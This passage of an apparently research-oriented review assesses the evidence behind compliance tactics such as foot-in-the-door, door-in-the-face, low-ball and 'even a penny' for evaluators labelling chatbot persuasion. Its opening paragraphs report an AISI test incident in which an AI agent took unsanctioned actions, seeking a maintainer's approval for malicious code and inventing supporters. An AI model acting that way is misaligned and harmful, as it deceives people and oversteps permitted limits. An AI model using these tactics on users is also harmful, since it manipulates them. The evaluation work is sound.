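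The request to the maintainer also differed from a request for a donation, because approving a change lets someone else's code run wherever people install the software. The closest parallel in the classic experiments may be Freedman and Fraser's request to let a group of men into the home, but the men's access would end when they left. Permission given to an AI agent can last for months, and the person who grants it may not know what the agent will do with it.

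This differs from low-ball because the agent had no reason ever to reveal that the code was malicious, so the maintainer would have had no chance to back out. The two are similar in that the harm would emerge only after the maintainer agreed. For requests like this, a tactic label should come with a record of what the permission would allow, how long it would last and whether the agent described it truthfully.

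AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. Agents took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 test runs, and almost all of those actions came from one model. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters, and mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. It is also unclear whether the agent understood that the maintainer was real. Evaluators therefore can't use the incident to estimate how common invented supporters will be, but it does show that a model can invent them without being told to.

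## How well foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball hold up

The effects psychologists have measured for compliance tactics help evaluators only if those effects are real and the conversation meets the conditions that produce them. Researchers have tested foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face and low-ball often enough to check whether their effects are real and which conditions they depend on.

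### Foot-in-the-door

In foot-in-the-door, the larger request may come from the same person or from someone else, and it may follow within a minute or after several weeks. The technique can work even when people fail at the small favour. Dolinski had a man ask passers-by in a Polish city for directions to a street that did not exist, and nearly everyone tried to help and failed. A little further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had not met the man.

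Freedman and Fraser's billboard experiment also tested how similar the two requests have to be. They gave four groups of homeowners different small requests and returned two weeks later to ask about the road-safety billboard.

| Small request | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 47.6% |
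| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None (control) | 16.7% |

People who had first been asked to sign a petition about California's beauty were almost three times as likely as the control group to accept a road safety billboard, even though the two topics have little to do with each other.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of the original paper, shows that these percentages include people who refused the small request. In the earlier telephone experiment, about a third of the women refused to answer questions about soap, and none of them later agreed to let the men into their homes. The 53% who agreed to the visit therefore all came from the other two thirds, so roughly 80% of the women who granted the small request also granted the large one. Freedman and Fraser were right to count everyone. The control group still included its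 least obliging members, so comparing its 22% with that 80% would be unfair.

The billboard experiment is harder to interpret. Freedman and Fraser did not report how many homeowners granted the small request, so merely hearing it may have had some effect. They also assigned homes to groups by block instead of individually. Neighbours often resemble one another, and with only about 20 homes in a group, one block of cooperative neighbours could have changed the result a good deal.

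### Why granting a small request might matter

Freedman and Fraser's explanation is that people who help once start to see themselves as helpful. The psychologist Daryl Bem called this kind of inference self-perception. He argued that people often work out what they like from what they do. Someone who watches soap operas every day without being paid or forced to concludes that she must enjoy them. If she were paid to watch, she would have no reason to conclude this.

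Paying people for the small favour should therefore spoil the tactic. In 1979 Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues telephoned people to ask for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. About 64% of the unpaid group agreed, compared with 45% of a control group and 33% of those offered money. In *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard and colleagues pooled the early experiments and also found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

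An experiment with children gives the theory some indirect support. Young children rarely use their own past behaviour to predict what they will do next, so the tactic should not work on them. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues asked children to donate one of their six prize coupons to poor children, and a day or two later asked them to sort coloured paper for children in hospital instead of playing. The earlier gift did not affect five- and six-year-olds, but it clearly made ten- and eleven-year-olds more willing to sort the paper.

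Other results fit self-perception badly. People should learn more about themselves from a bigger first favour, but Dillard and colleagues did not find that more effort led to a stronger effect. In 1995 Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and compliance in the same people. Granting a small request made some people see themselves as more altruistic, and made different people more likely to grant a large one. Dolinski (2009) also points out that most people hear several requests a day and refuse some of them. The homeowners had probably turned someone down in the two weeks before they heard about the billboard, and each refusal should have made them see themselves as less helpful.

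Cialdini explains foot-in-the-door by people's wish to be consistent. They need only remember the small favour when they hear the larger request, without any lasting change in self-image. In 1995 he and two colleagues measured how much people valued consistency and then asked them to complete a 50-item questionnaire. Among those who valued consistency highly, 66% agreed after a small request and 50% without one. Among the others, the figures were 68% and 71%. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two groups agreed at almost the same rate after a small request and differed mainly when there was none.

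Burger (1999) argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several processes operate at once. A small request may change how people see themselves and make them want to be consistent, but it may also provoke reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be pushing. The outcome depends on the balance between these processes, which would explain why the tactic sometimes fails or even lowers compliance.

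Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that foot-in-the-door can reduce compliance. They varied whether the large request came immediately after the small one or two days later, and whether the same person made both. In three of the four combinations, people were more likely to agree to the large request than if they had heard it alone. They were less likely to agree when the same person made both requests with no delay.

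A chatbot that gets someone to sign a petition and then asks for a donation in its next message uses that same combination. It doesn't always fail. In 1978, Peter Reingen got more donations for a heart disease charity by first asking students a few survey questions about it. But an evaluator who finds a small request followed by a large one can't assume that the sequence made the person more likely to agree.

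### Foot-in-the-door in later studies

Dillard and colleagues found an average effect of r = .17, but the tactic needed a prosocial topic, such as charity or road safety. It may therefore be of little use to a chatbot that sells insurance.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, gives a more recent estimate. It pooled 217 effects from studies with 31,242 participants to test whether doing something good makes people behave better or worse afterwards. Some psychologists expect worse behaviour, because people who have just done a good deed may feel entitled to a lapse. One good deed reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests. The average effect in those experiments was g = −0.44 (95% CI −0.59 to −0.29), where a negative value means more good behaviour.

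Hedges' g measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Ferguson and colleagues coded lapses as positive and consistent good behaviour as negative, so −0.44 is evidence for the tactic. It is equivalent to an r of about .21. An effect of that size would raise compliance from 30 people in 100 to about 50.

The same meta-analysis fits poorly with self-perception theory. Some of the other experiments asked participants to write about their good qualities or recall a time they had helped someone. These exercises should also make people see themselves as helpful, but they did not reliably lead to better behaviour, so something about granting another person's request seems to matter.

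A pooled average can't show whether the original foot-in-the-door experiment would work again. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) repeated Freedman and Fraser's request to inspect people's household products, in two countries, ten years apart.

| Country | 2003 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Effective | No significant effect |
| Poland | Not effective | No significant effect |

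Only one of the four attempts succeeded, and Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski note that nobody has matched the original effect size since 1966. But people have also become less willing to agree to the request itself. Compliance fell between 2003 and 2013, and Macmillan Learning's article questions whether any woman today would let five or six strange men into her home for two hours because of a phone call. When almost everyone refuses, a tactic can make little difference. The failures are good evidence against expecting a gap of 31 percentage points, but weaker evidence against the smaller average effect.

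### Door-in-the-face

In door-in-the-face, the large request comes first. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) first tested it in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, with 72 students at Arizona State University in groups of 24. The target request was to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. In the group that heard only this request, 4 students (16.7%) agreed. The experimenters first asked another group to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After refusing, 12 students (50%) agreed to the zoo trip.

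To check whether the zoo trip had simply seemed easy next to two years of counselling, the experimenters described both jobs to the remaining students and let them choose either one. Only 25% of these students agreed to go to the zoo.

Another possibility was that asking twice shows how much the requester needs help. In a further experiment, a requester asked students to go with a group of young people on a two-hour museum trip, and then to go with the same group on a two-hour zoo trip. A third agreed to the zoo trip, about the same as in the control group. The tactic therefore seems to work only when the requester visibly asks for less the second time.

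### Concession, guilt or responsibility

Cialdini and colleagues concluded that door-in-the-face works because people see the smaller request as a concession and feel obliged to make one in return. This would explain why the tactic stops working when a different person makes the smaller request, since that person has not conceded anything.

The effect of delay is harder to explain this way. In another experiment from 1975, Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes asked people to give 15 road-safety brochures to friends. Of those who heard only this request, 62% agreed. Nearly 90% agreed when they had just refused to spend two hours counting cars, but only 50% did when seven to ten days passed between the requests. People often return favours years later, so it is odd that this obligation should disappear so quickly. Pooled studies have also not found that larger concessions work better, although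 they should create stronger obligations.

The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge proposed guilt instead. In their account, refusing to help young offenders makes people feel guilty, and agreeing to the zoo trip relieves the guilt. Guilt fades with time, which would explain why the tactic weakens when the second request is delayed. People also rarely feel guilty about refusing to buy a vacuum cleaner, which would explain why the tactic works better for charities than for businesses. Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule found further support in 2008. When requesters added that they would understand a refusal, the tactic became weaker, presumably because people felt less guilty about saying no.

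Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, favour a third explanation, social responsibility. On this account, refusing reminds people that they believe they should help those who deserve it. They argue that this best explains when the tactic works, such as with prosocial causes. But both guilt and a sense of responsibility should also make people more willing to help a different requester, and the experiments have not found that. The concession account still explains this result best.

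If guilt or responsibility plays a part in door-in-the-face, the tactic should fail when people think they ought to refuse. Magdalena Paska tested this in a supermarket car park by asking drivers to sign a petition to abolish parking spaces for disabled people. When she asked directly, 37.5% signed. Among drivers who had first refused a request to collect signatures, 12.5% signed. Starting with a larger request may therefore put people off a cause they recognise as wrong, but it would not protect them from a fraudster posing as a charity.

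In an experiment with 400 students, Dolinski found that delay has opposite effects after people agree to a first request and after they refuse one. He asked the students for two favours for a blind student, in varying order. One was to fill in a 30-minute questionnaire, and the other was to record five pages of a textbook. About half agreed to the first favour, whichever it was.

| Answer to the first request | Agreed to the second when asked at once | Agreed to the second two or three days later |
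|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 76% |
| No | 58% | 39% |

A requester should therefore wait after a yes but ask for something else immediately after a no. The 58% is surprising because only one of the 16 students who refused the first trip in the museum and zoo experiment agreed to the second. Dolinski's two favours were equally demanding but very different, and students may have seen the second as an easier alternative. An evaluator who looks for door-in-the-face only where the second request is objectively smaller could miss such cases.

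### Door-in-the-face in later studies

In 1984, Dillard and colleagues found an average effect of r = .15 for door-in-the-face and concluded that, like foot-in-the-door, it worked only when the topic was prosocial. The 2012 review by Feeley and colleagues found an average of r = .126 for verbal compliance (78 comparisons) and a non-significant .052 for behavioural compliance (39 comparisons). If 30 in 100 people would comply without the technique, an effect of .052 would raise that to only about 35.

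*50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* is a little more favourable, with averages of .14 and .08. It covered more comparisons, so it could detect a smaller behavioural effect, and behavioural effects had also grown over time. In both reviews, the tactic raised verbal compliance more when few people would have agreed to the direct request.

The reviews appear to disagree about requests for money. Feeley and colleagues found that the tactic was better at getting people to agree to volunteer or take part in research than to agree to donate. The 50-year review found that its effect on actual behavior was larger for donating than for volunteering. Both findings could be true, because people who agree to volunteer can easily fail to show up later, while people who agree to donate often pay on the spot.

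Door-in-the-face can also fail for practical reasons. Boster and colleagues asked passers-by to watch a bicycle for 20 minutes and, when they refused, for ten. Only 20% agreed to the ten minutes. People may have doubted that someone who had just asked for 20 minutes would be back in ten. A different tactic, asking people why they had refused and then arguing with their reasons, got 60% to agree.

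Cialdini's original door-in-the-face experiment has a better replication record than Freedman and Fraser's. For *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues put Cialdini's requests to 410 people at the University of Cologne. They found almost the same pattern as in Arizona, and further analyses supported the idea of reciprocal concessions. Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology contrasts this with a large 2015 project that replicated no more than 25% of the social-psychological findings it tested. The Cologne result is good evidence that the tactic gets people to agree to a zoo trip, but it doesn't settle the doubts about whether they would turn up.

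### Low-ball

A car dealer uses low-ball by agreeing on a price with a customer and then claiming to discover that the car costs $500 more. Cialdini and three colleagues published the first experiments on the tactic in 1978. In one, they asked students to take part in a psychology study and told them only after they agreed that it started at seven in the morning. Of these 34 students, 18 turned up (53%), compared with 7 of the 29 who were told about the early start before deciding (24%). In two further experiments, compliance was 60% with the tactic in both, compared with 20% in one and 31% in the other without it.

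*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published comparisons, including these three. Of 914 people who were low-balled, 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% of 835 people who heard the full terms at the start. The odds ratio was 2.41, and the correlation was .21.

Burger and Caputo added up the participants from every study. Their totals show a gap of 21 percentage points, close to the average gap of about 22 points within the 19 comparisons, so the result is little affected by adding up studies whose requests differ in difficulty and whose groups differ in size. In one study of smokers asked to go without tobacco, 75% complied after a low-ball, compared with 4% of the control group. Without that study, the gap is still about 19 points. Because the analysis covers only published studies, the true effect may be smaller.

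Cialdini and colleagues argued that people who say yes become committed to the action, so they go ahead even after the terms get worse. In 1981 Jerry Burger and Richard Petty suggested that people are instead, or also, committed to the person who asked. In their two experiments, the low-ball effect shrank or disappeared when someone else announced the worse terms. Commitment to the action alone can't easily explain this, because the action was the same whoever announced them. The tactic might therefore be weaker if a company's chatbot quoted a price and an employee then revealed an extra fee.

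People may also worry about looking insincere or cheap if they back out. Burger and Cornelius tested this in 2003 by interrupting some participants before they could say yes aloud. These participants were significantly less likely to accept the worse terms than those who had spoken. But saying yes aloud could also strengthen a commitment to the action or the requester, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Burger and Caputo think all three explanations probably contribute.

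The tactic works only if people feel free to refuse the first offer, and it seems to need a small increase in cost. In one experiment, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked everyone to give $2 to the American Cancer Society, but some had first agreed to give less.

| Amount first requested | Gave $2 |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1 | 18.9% |
| 50 cents | 10.8% |
| $2 (control) | 26.3% |

With fewer than 40 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but other studies found effects in the same direction. Low-ball failed to raise compliance in four of the 19 comparisons, and in all four the cost increased by a lot. When Burger and Caputo combined the comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half, 27.6% of people complied after a low-ball and 35.5% in the control groups, but the difference was not significant. A large increase may make people feel tricked, or the low first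 price may make the final one seem unreasonable. The imaginary chatbot that added a £90 joining fee to insurance at £10 a month would probably have lost many customers.

Low-ball may depend less on a good cause than the other two tactics. Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual found in 2014 that it also worked for deviant requests. In one of their experiments, 80% of people complied after a low-ball and 38% without it. Evidence from sales is much weaker, even though car dealers are the standard example. Motes and Woodside made two comparisons with potential buyers. In the first, 5% complied after a low-ball and 20% in the control group. In the second, 10% complied in both groups. Both comparisons used large price increases and only 20 people per group, so they do not show how a small increase would affect real customers.

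### How the three tactics compare

| Tactic | Pooled effect | Conditions | Replication record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | r = .17 in 1984; about .21 for prosocial requests in 2024 | Prosocial topic; no payment for the small favour; a delay or a different second requester is safer | Founding procedure worked in Ukraine in 2003, but not there in 2013 or in Poland in either year |
| Door-in-the-face | r = .14 for saying yes and .08 for doing it | Prosocial topic; same requester; little or no delay | Founding experiment worked again in Cologne |
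| Low-ball | r = .21 | Small increase in cost; free choice; same requester; agreement stated aloud | 15 of 19 published comparisons favoured the tactic, including the three founding experiments |

Door-in-the-face has the strongest evidence of the three for getting people to say yes. Its average effect on verbal compliance is based on 89 comparisons, and a replication of the original experiment with more than five times as many people also found the effect. But it is the weakest of the three tactics, especially when people have to act on what they agreed to.

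Low-ball has a larger average effect than door-in-the-face, but the estimate comes from only 1,749 people and does not separate promises from actions. Foot-in-the-door has a similar average effect for prosocial requests, but its founding experiment has mostly failed to replicate. Evaluators could reasonably include all three as labels if they also record who made each request, how much time passed between requests and how much the burden of complying changed. Without those details, they could assign a positive effect size to a conversation in which the tactic would probably have backfired.

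## How well favours, "even a penny" and other single-message tactics hold up

An LLM judge can easily spot the phrase "even a penny will help" in a single reply. Several other tactics also fit into one message, such as telling people they are free to refuse. Pre-giving can too, if a chatbot offers unrequested help and then asks for something in the same reply. These tactics should be easier to label than sequences of requests, so knowing which of them work is useful.

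### "Even a penny will help"

Cialdini and David Schroeder tested the phrase "even a penny will help" in 1976 with door-to-door collectors for the American Cancer Society. According to Dolinski, just under 29% of people gave after the standard appeal, compared with 50% when the collector added the phrase. The average donation was about the same with or without it, so collectors who used the phrase raised much more money.

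If the two groups were the same size, these percentages give an r of about .22 and an odds ratio of 2.5. The first experiments on a tactic often report larger effects than later studies find, as Freedman and Fraser's did, but this one is close to the later averages. *The Legitimization of Paltry Favors Effect* (Andrews, Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) pooled 19 studies with 2,730 participants. Leaving out postal requests and studies that counted pledges instead of gifts gave an r of .18 and an odds ratio of 2.41.

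Russell and Boster (2014) report in *Measuring the Locus of Causality as a Means of Generating Explanations* that the average r was only .11 with those studies included. If 30 in 100 people would give without the phrase, an r of .18 would raise that to about 48, and an r of .11 to about 40. The lower average may come from a postal experiment by William DeJong and Arvo Oopik, in which the phrase did not increase the share of people who gave. Dolinski suggests that most people may never have read the appeal because the envelope held so much other material. Pledges seem a less likely cause, because they produced slightly larger effects than gifts on the spot.

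The phrase also helps with requests for things other than money. Dolinski and colleagues asked people in the Polish city of Wrocław to pass leaflets on to acquaintances. When they added that every single leaflet would count, the share who took a packet rose from just under 31% to over 43%. Nicolas Guéguen had people recruiting blood donors wear T-shirts that said "Even one donation in your lifetime will help", which raised the share of students who gave blood from under 10% to over 16%. When Junko Takada and Timothy Levine asked students to volunteer, adding "even a few minutes would help" raised agreement from 14% to 23%, but their groups were too small to rule out chance.

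### More donors, but not always more money

Charities want to know how much money the phrase brings in as well as how many people give. Two later meta-analyses disagree about the amount raised.

Bolkan and Rains (2017), in *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique*, found that more people said yes when a request included a phrase like "even a penny" (r = .22, from 34 comparisons with 3,181 people). But the phrase also made the average gift smaller (r = −.23, from 11 comparisons), and the totals were similar with and without it. Lee, Moon and Feeley (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Legitimization of Paltry Favors Compliance Strategy*, also found that more people said yes, but in their analysis the average gift did not fall markedly and the phrase raised more money overall.

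Some invented figures show how both results could arise. Suppose that a charity asks 100 people in each case.

| | Donors | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 30 | $2.00 | $60 |
| With the phrase, same total | 50 | $1.20 | $60 |
| With the phrase, higher total | 50 | $1.40 | $70 |

The average gift falls in both cases with the phrase, but for different reasons. If the total stays at $60, some of the 30 people who would have given anyway must be giving less, because otherwise the 20 extra donors would have raised the total. If the total rises to $70, the original 30 could all still be giving $2, with the newcomers adding 50 cents each. A smaller average gift therefore doesn't prove that the phrase makes people who would have given anyway give less. Comparing only donors' gifts can mislead because, although researchers randomly assign people to hear the phrase, the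 people who then give are not a random group.

The two meta-analyses also drew on different evidence. Bolkan and Rains compared totals only in American samples, while Lee and colleagues found that the phrase's effect on gift size varied by country. Dolinski and colleagues, who work in Poland, ran some of the experiments in which the phrase increased gifts, and leaving out such studies would make the totals look less favourable.

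The evidence for "similar totals" is also weaker than it sounds. Across 18 comparisons, the average total was about $49 with the phrase and $46 without it. The totals varied so much between studies that the data would fit a true difference anywhere from $13 less to $19 more with the phrase.

The phrase raised compliance by two thirds in both of the invented cases, but in one of them the charity gained nothing. An evaluator who counted only the people who said yes would miss that difference. For donations, the amount raised per person asked is the better measure. Hackenburg and colleagues reported it when they compared Claude with professional canvassers.

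Suggesting a small gift can even reduce the amount people say they would give. In *The Negative Effects of Small Gift References in Charitable Bequest Marketing*, James and Routley (2025) tested a kind of appeal charities use to encourage gifts in wills, such as "even 1% of your estate can make a big difference". They randomly assigned American adults to read one of ten versions of a short message and analysed the answers of 939 people. The stated likelihood of leaving a gift averaged 48.6% among those who read about "a gift in a will" and 43.4% among those who read about a gift of 1% of their estate, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 29.2% of the second group said they would leave a charity at least a tenth of their estate, compared with 50.5% of the first.

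This result may not apply to door-to-door collections. One per cent of an estate can be thousands of dollars, which is not a paltry sum, and participants only stated intentions. James and Routley also point out that a small first donation can lead to years of further gifts, whereas people leave only one estate. A charity might therefore accept a smaller gift on the doorstep to win a new donor, but it doesn't have that reason to accept a smaller gift in a will.

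### Why the phrase works

Cialdini and Schroeder thought that the phrase "even a penny" takes away people's excuses, since someone who would normally say "I can't afford it" cannot say so about a penny. If this is right, any wording that makes a tiny gift acceptable should work, even if it does not make the charity seem poor. They tested this by having collectors say they had already received contributions "from a penny and up". The new wording worked about as well as the original, and a further study indicated that it did not make the charity seem desperate for money.

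Another explanation is that people worry about how they look, since refusing to give even a penny seems mean. If so, the phrase should work best when the collector is present and can take the money at once. Reeves, Macolini and Martin (1987), in *Legitimizing Paltry Contributions*, found that the phrase increased donations made on the spot, but that virtually nobody gave when they had to post the money later. This supports the explanation less than it seems to, because any advantage of the phrase would be hard to detect when almost no one gives.

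Russell and Boster looked for concern about image in people's explanations of their choices. They asked 139 students to imagine someone collecting for a food bank, with or without the "even a penny" phrase. Among those who said they would refuse, 97% blamed something outside themselves, such as a lack of money. Among those who said they would give, 81% pointed to their own character or their support for the cause. The students clearly wanted to look good, but this analysis combined those who had read the phrase with those who had not, so people may explain their choices this way whatever the collector says.

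"Even a penny" might also suggest that the charity badly needs money, since it will accept pennies. If so, the phrase should work even when nobody is watching but fail when people have no reason to think the charity is poor. The success of "from a penny and up" suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

Bolkan and Rains compared studies and found support for both concern about image and perceived need as explanations. Lee and colleagues tested 14 features of the studies, and none explained why "even a penny" increased compliance more in some than in others. Such comparisons are only suggestive, because studies that differ in how public the donation was usually differ in other ways too. The effect on the number of people who give is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

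### Doing a favour first

The psychologist Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment on pre-giving in 1971. Each participant took part in a study alongside someone who seemed to be another student but was working for Regan. During a break, this assistant left the room and in some cases returned with a Coca-Cola for the participant. The assistant later asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. Participants given the drink bought about twice as many as those who were not.

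The usual explanation is that people feel obliged to return a favour because of the norm of reciprocity. But a free drink might also make them like the giver more or feel grateful, and either could make them more willing to buy a ticket. Regan had some participants overhear the assistant being rude on the telephone. The drink increased sales for the rude assistant too, so liking alone cannot explain the result.

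People might also return a favour only to avoid looking ungrateful. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) tested this with 166 students in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*. Some students received a small favour, and all then heard a request. In the public condition, they expected the person who did the favour to find out whether they had complied. In the private condition, they did not. Students complied more in public, but the favour also seemed to increase compliance in private, which suggests that fear of looking ungrateful is not the only reason people return favours.

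Favours do not always increase compliance. In *Experimental clues in favor of a generalized norm of reciprocity*, Meineri, Dupré and colleagues cite research by Boster and others in which favours had no effect when the requester asked for something antisocial. In 1997, Burger and colleagues found that giving students a free soft drink made them more willing to help the giver soon afterwards, but not a week later. Gratitude explains this better than a sense of debt, since a debt should still be owed after a week, while feelings fade quickly. The students may also have simply forgotten the drink.

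Chuan, Kessler and Milkman (2018), in *Field study of charitable giving reveals that reciprocity decays over time*, criticise such experiments for using few people and unusual situations. They add that participants often had to refuse the giver in person, so the experiments could not separate a fading wish to reciprocate from fading social pressure. Their own study used records of 18,515 patients from an American hospital system that mails donation requests to former patients.

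The hospitals sent these letters in batches, each covering everyone whose first visit fell within the same two months, so patients who got a letter on the same day could have visited up to 60 days apart. Since patients did not know when the letters would go out, the length of their wait was close to random. Each extra 30 days of waiting reduced the likelihood of a donation by about 30%. Patients opened the letters at home, so they were not giving to please someone in front of them.

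Chuan and colleagues' result is more convincing on timing than the soft drink experiment, but medical care is an unusual favour because patients ask for it, and they or their insurers usually pay. The study also had no comparison group of untreated people who received a letter, so it measures how donations fell with time rather than how many of them the care produced. Forgetting could explain some of the fall here too.

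A requester who has done someone a favour should therefore ask soon, whereas one using foot-in-the-door should wait after getting the small yes. Chuan and colleagues considered whether patients might resent an early letter as opportunistic, but earlier letters brought in more donations.

A compliment can also serve as a favour. For *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, Kirchler and Palan (2017) bought ice cream and döner kebabs, and either complimented or tipped the seller before the food was prepared. Sellers gave larger portions in both cases. Tips had the stronger effect, but the effect of compliments grew over repeated visits. Nobody asked for a larger portion, so the study shows that people repay kindness, but not that kindness makes them agree to a request. The sellers' liking for the customer explains the larger portions as easily as a sense of obligation does.

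Thanking people seems to do less. Samek reports a field experiment in which charities phoned donors to thank them for an earlier gift. Fundraising professionals predicted the calls would increase the number who gave again by about 80%. The calls had no effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase anywhere near that size. Donors may have seen the call as a response to their own gift rather than a new favour they should return.

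The evidence on pre-giving gives stronger grounds for rejecting simple explanations than for choosing between obligation and gratitude. An evaluator who labels the tactic should record what the favour was and how long the requester waited before making the request. A helpful answer to a user's question does not count as pre-giving, because the user asked for it.

### "But you are free to refuse"

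In 2000, Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had a young man ask shoppers for change for the bus, and 10% gave him some. When he added "but you are free to accept or to refuse", which was already true, 47.5% gave him money, and they gave about twice as much on average.

Telling people that they are free to refuse can also affect what they do after they agree. Dolinski describes an experiment in which researchers asked 258 people to keep a record for a month of how they sorted their rubbish. About 41% of the control group agreed, compared with 76% of those who heard that they were free to refuse. "Do as you like" worked equally well, so the exact words do not seem to matter. The tactic also made people more likely to carry out the task.

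Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies with over 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, it found that the phrase doubled the chance that people would agree, but worked less well when the request was not made face to face. A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average effect of g = 0.44 (95% CI 0.36 to 0.51). This is about the same as the average for foot-in-the-door with prosocial requests (r of about .21) and roughly half the effect implied by the bus experiment. An effect of that size would raise compliance from 10% to about 20%, or from 30% to about 50%, so the phrase doubles compliance only when few people would otherwise agree.

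The later meta-analysis also rated only seven of the studies as having a low risk of bias. A narrow confidence interval is not very reassuring if most of the studies share the same faults, because pooling makes the estimate more precise without removing those faults. Guéguen also took part in many of the experiments, including most of those Dolinski describes, so replications by unconnected researchers would be especially valuable.

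People dislike losing their freedom, and the phrase may work by reassuring them that they have not lost it. That would explain some differences between countries. Pascual and others found that it worked very well in France, well in Romania, only slightly in Russia and the Ivory Coast, and hardly at all in China. Dolinski attributes this to the greater value that people in individualistic cultures place on deciding for themselves. Five countries that differ in many other ways are too few to test that idea properly.

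A related experiment shows that an apparent offer of freedom can also add pressure. Michael Patch, Vicky Hoang and Anthony Stahelski asked students to interview their acquaintances, and told some of the students to say so if they found the request inappropriate. Agreement was 49% with this invitation and 34% without it. The researchers think that people found it easier to agree than to tell a polite stranger that the request was inappropriate. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a chatbot is respecting a user's autonomy just because it invites them to object.

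### Odd prices, better offers and empty reasons

Disrupt-then-reframe follows a slightly confusing phrase with a reason to accept. Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles introduced it in a 1999 study of door-to-door card sales for a charity. The seller said that the cards cost 300 pennies, then explained that this was $3 and called it a bargain. More people bought the cards than when the seller simply gave the price as $3. Neither the odd price nor the bargain claim worked alone.

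Davis and Knowles suggested that the odd price briefly occupies the part of the mind that would think of objections, so the buyer accepts the next remark more readily. A 2009 meta-analysis by Carpenter and Boster found that the tactic increases compliance on average. But before using that result, an evaluator would have to find a confusing price followed by a claim that it is a bargain. A chatbot that gives only the confusing price may be deceptive, but it has not used this tactic.

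In the that's-not-all tactic, the seller improves an offer before the customer has answered. Burger tested it in 1986 at a cake stall. The seller told some customers that a cupcake cost 75 cents, then a moment later added that the price included two cookies. Others heard the same offer all at once. In the first group, 73% bought it, compared with 40% in the second. The first group may have felt that the seller had made a concession, as in door-in-the-face, although they had not refused anything.

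The tactic may depend on people giving the purchase little thought. In 1998, Pollock and colleagues found that it helped to sell a small, cheap box of chocolates but not a large, expensive one. Results from cake stalls are therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot can sell a yearly subscription by adding a "free" extra.

People may also comply when given something that merely sounds like a reason. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier.

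| Request | 5 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the second request gives no real reason. It still worked as well as the genuine reason when the favour was small, which Langer took as evidence that people often respond to the form of a request without considering its content. But the groups asked about five copies had only about 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% came from five people. When the favour was larger, the empty reason made no difference.

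Valerie Folkes partly replicated the experiment in 1985 and found that people did attend to the reason, even for a small favour. They were less willing to help someone whose reason was within their control, such as not wanting to wait, than someone whose reason was not. This result suggests that the textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Requests* oversimplifies when it cites Langer's work for the claim that people tend to comply automatically with small, polite requests.

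Politeness can lower compliance even when the request is small, as in a study of the word "please" that Dolinski describes. Michael Firmin and colleagues telephoned several hundred students to sell 50-cent cookies to help hungry people. When the caller asked "Will you purchase a cookie?", 79% agreed, but only 65.3% did when the caller added "please". They suggested that the word may have sounded suspicious, or made the purchase seem like a favour to the caller instead of help for the hungry.

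### Guilt, strange requests and flattering labels

Some other single-message tactics, such as appeals to guilt, are closer to the categories that AI evaluators already use. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) pooled 47 effects and found an average correlation of .26 between guilt and compliance, which would be high for a compliance tactic. But it measured the effect of guilt people felt, and a reply that fits DeepMind's cue for appeals to guilt may not make the user feel guilty. An evaluator who applied the .26 to every such reply would probably overestimate how much those replies change behaviour.

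The pique technique asks for something in an unusual way, such as "37 cents" instead of "some change", so that people think about the request instead of refusing out of habit. *A meta-analysis of the pique technique of compliance* found an r of .27 across 17 comparisons. The technique did better than a plain request when the amount was smaller, when the requester gave a reason and when the study took place in France. A label such as "unusual wording" would cover both this technique, which works by getting people to pay attention, and disrupt-then-reframe, which is supposed to work by distracting them.

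There is also some evidence that telling people they are helpful makes them more likely to help. This tactic resembles Marwell and Schmitt's positive altercasting. Angelo Strenta and William DeJong gave students a personality test and told some of them, chosen at random, that the results showed they were kind and thoughtful. Soon afterwards, someone dropped 500 index cards nearby. Of the students told they were kind and thoughtful, 70% helped pick up the cards, compared with 50% of those who received no feedback. Only 36% of those told they were intelligent helped, so praise in general does not explain the result.

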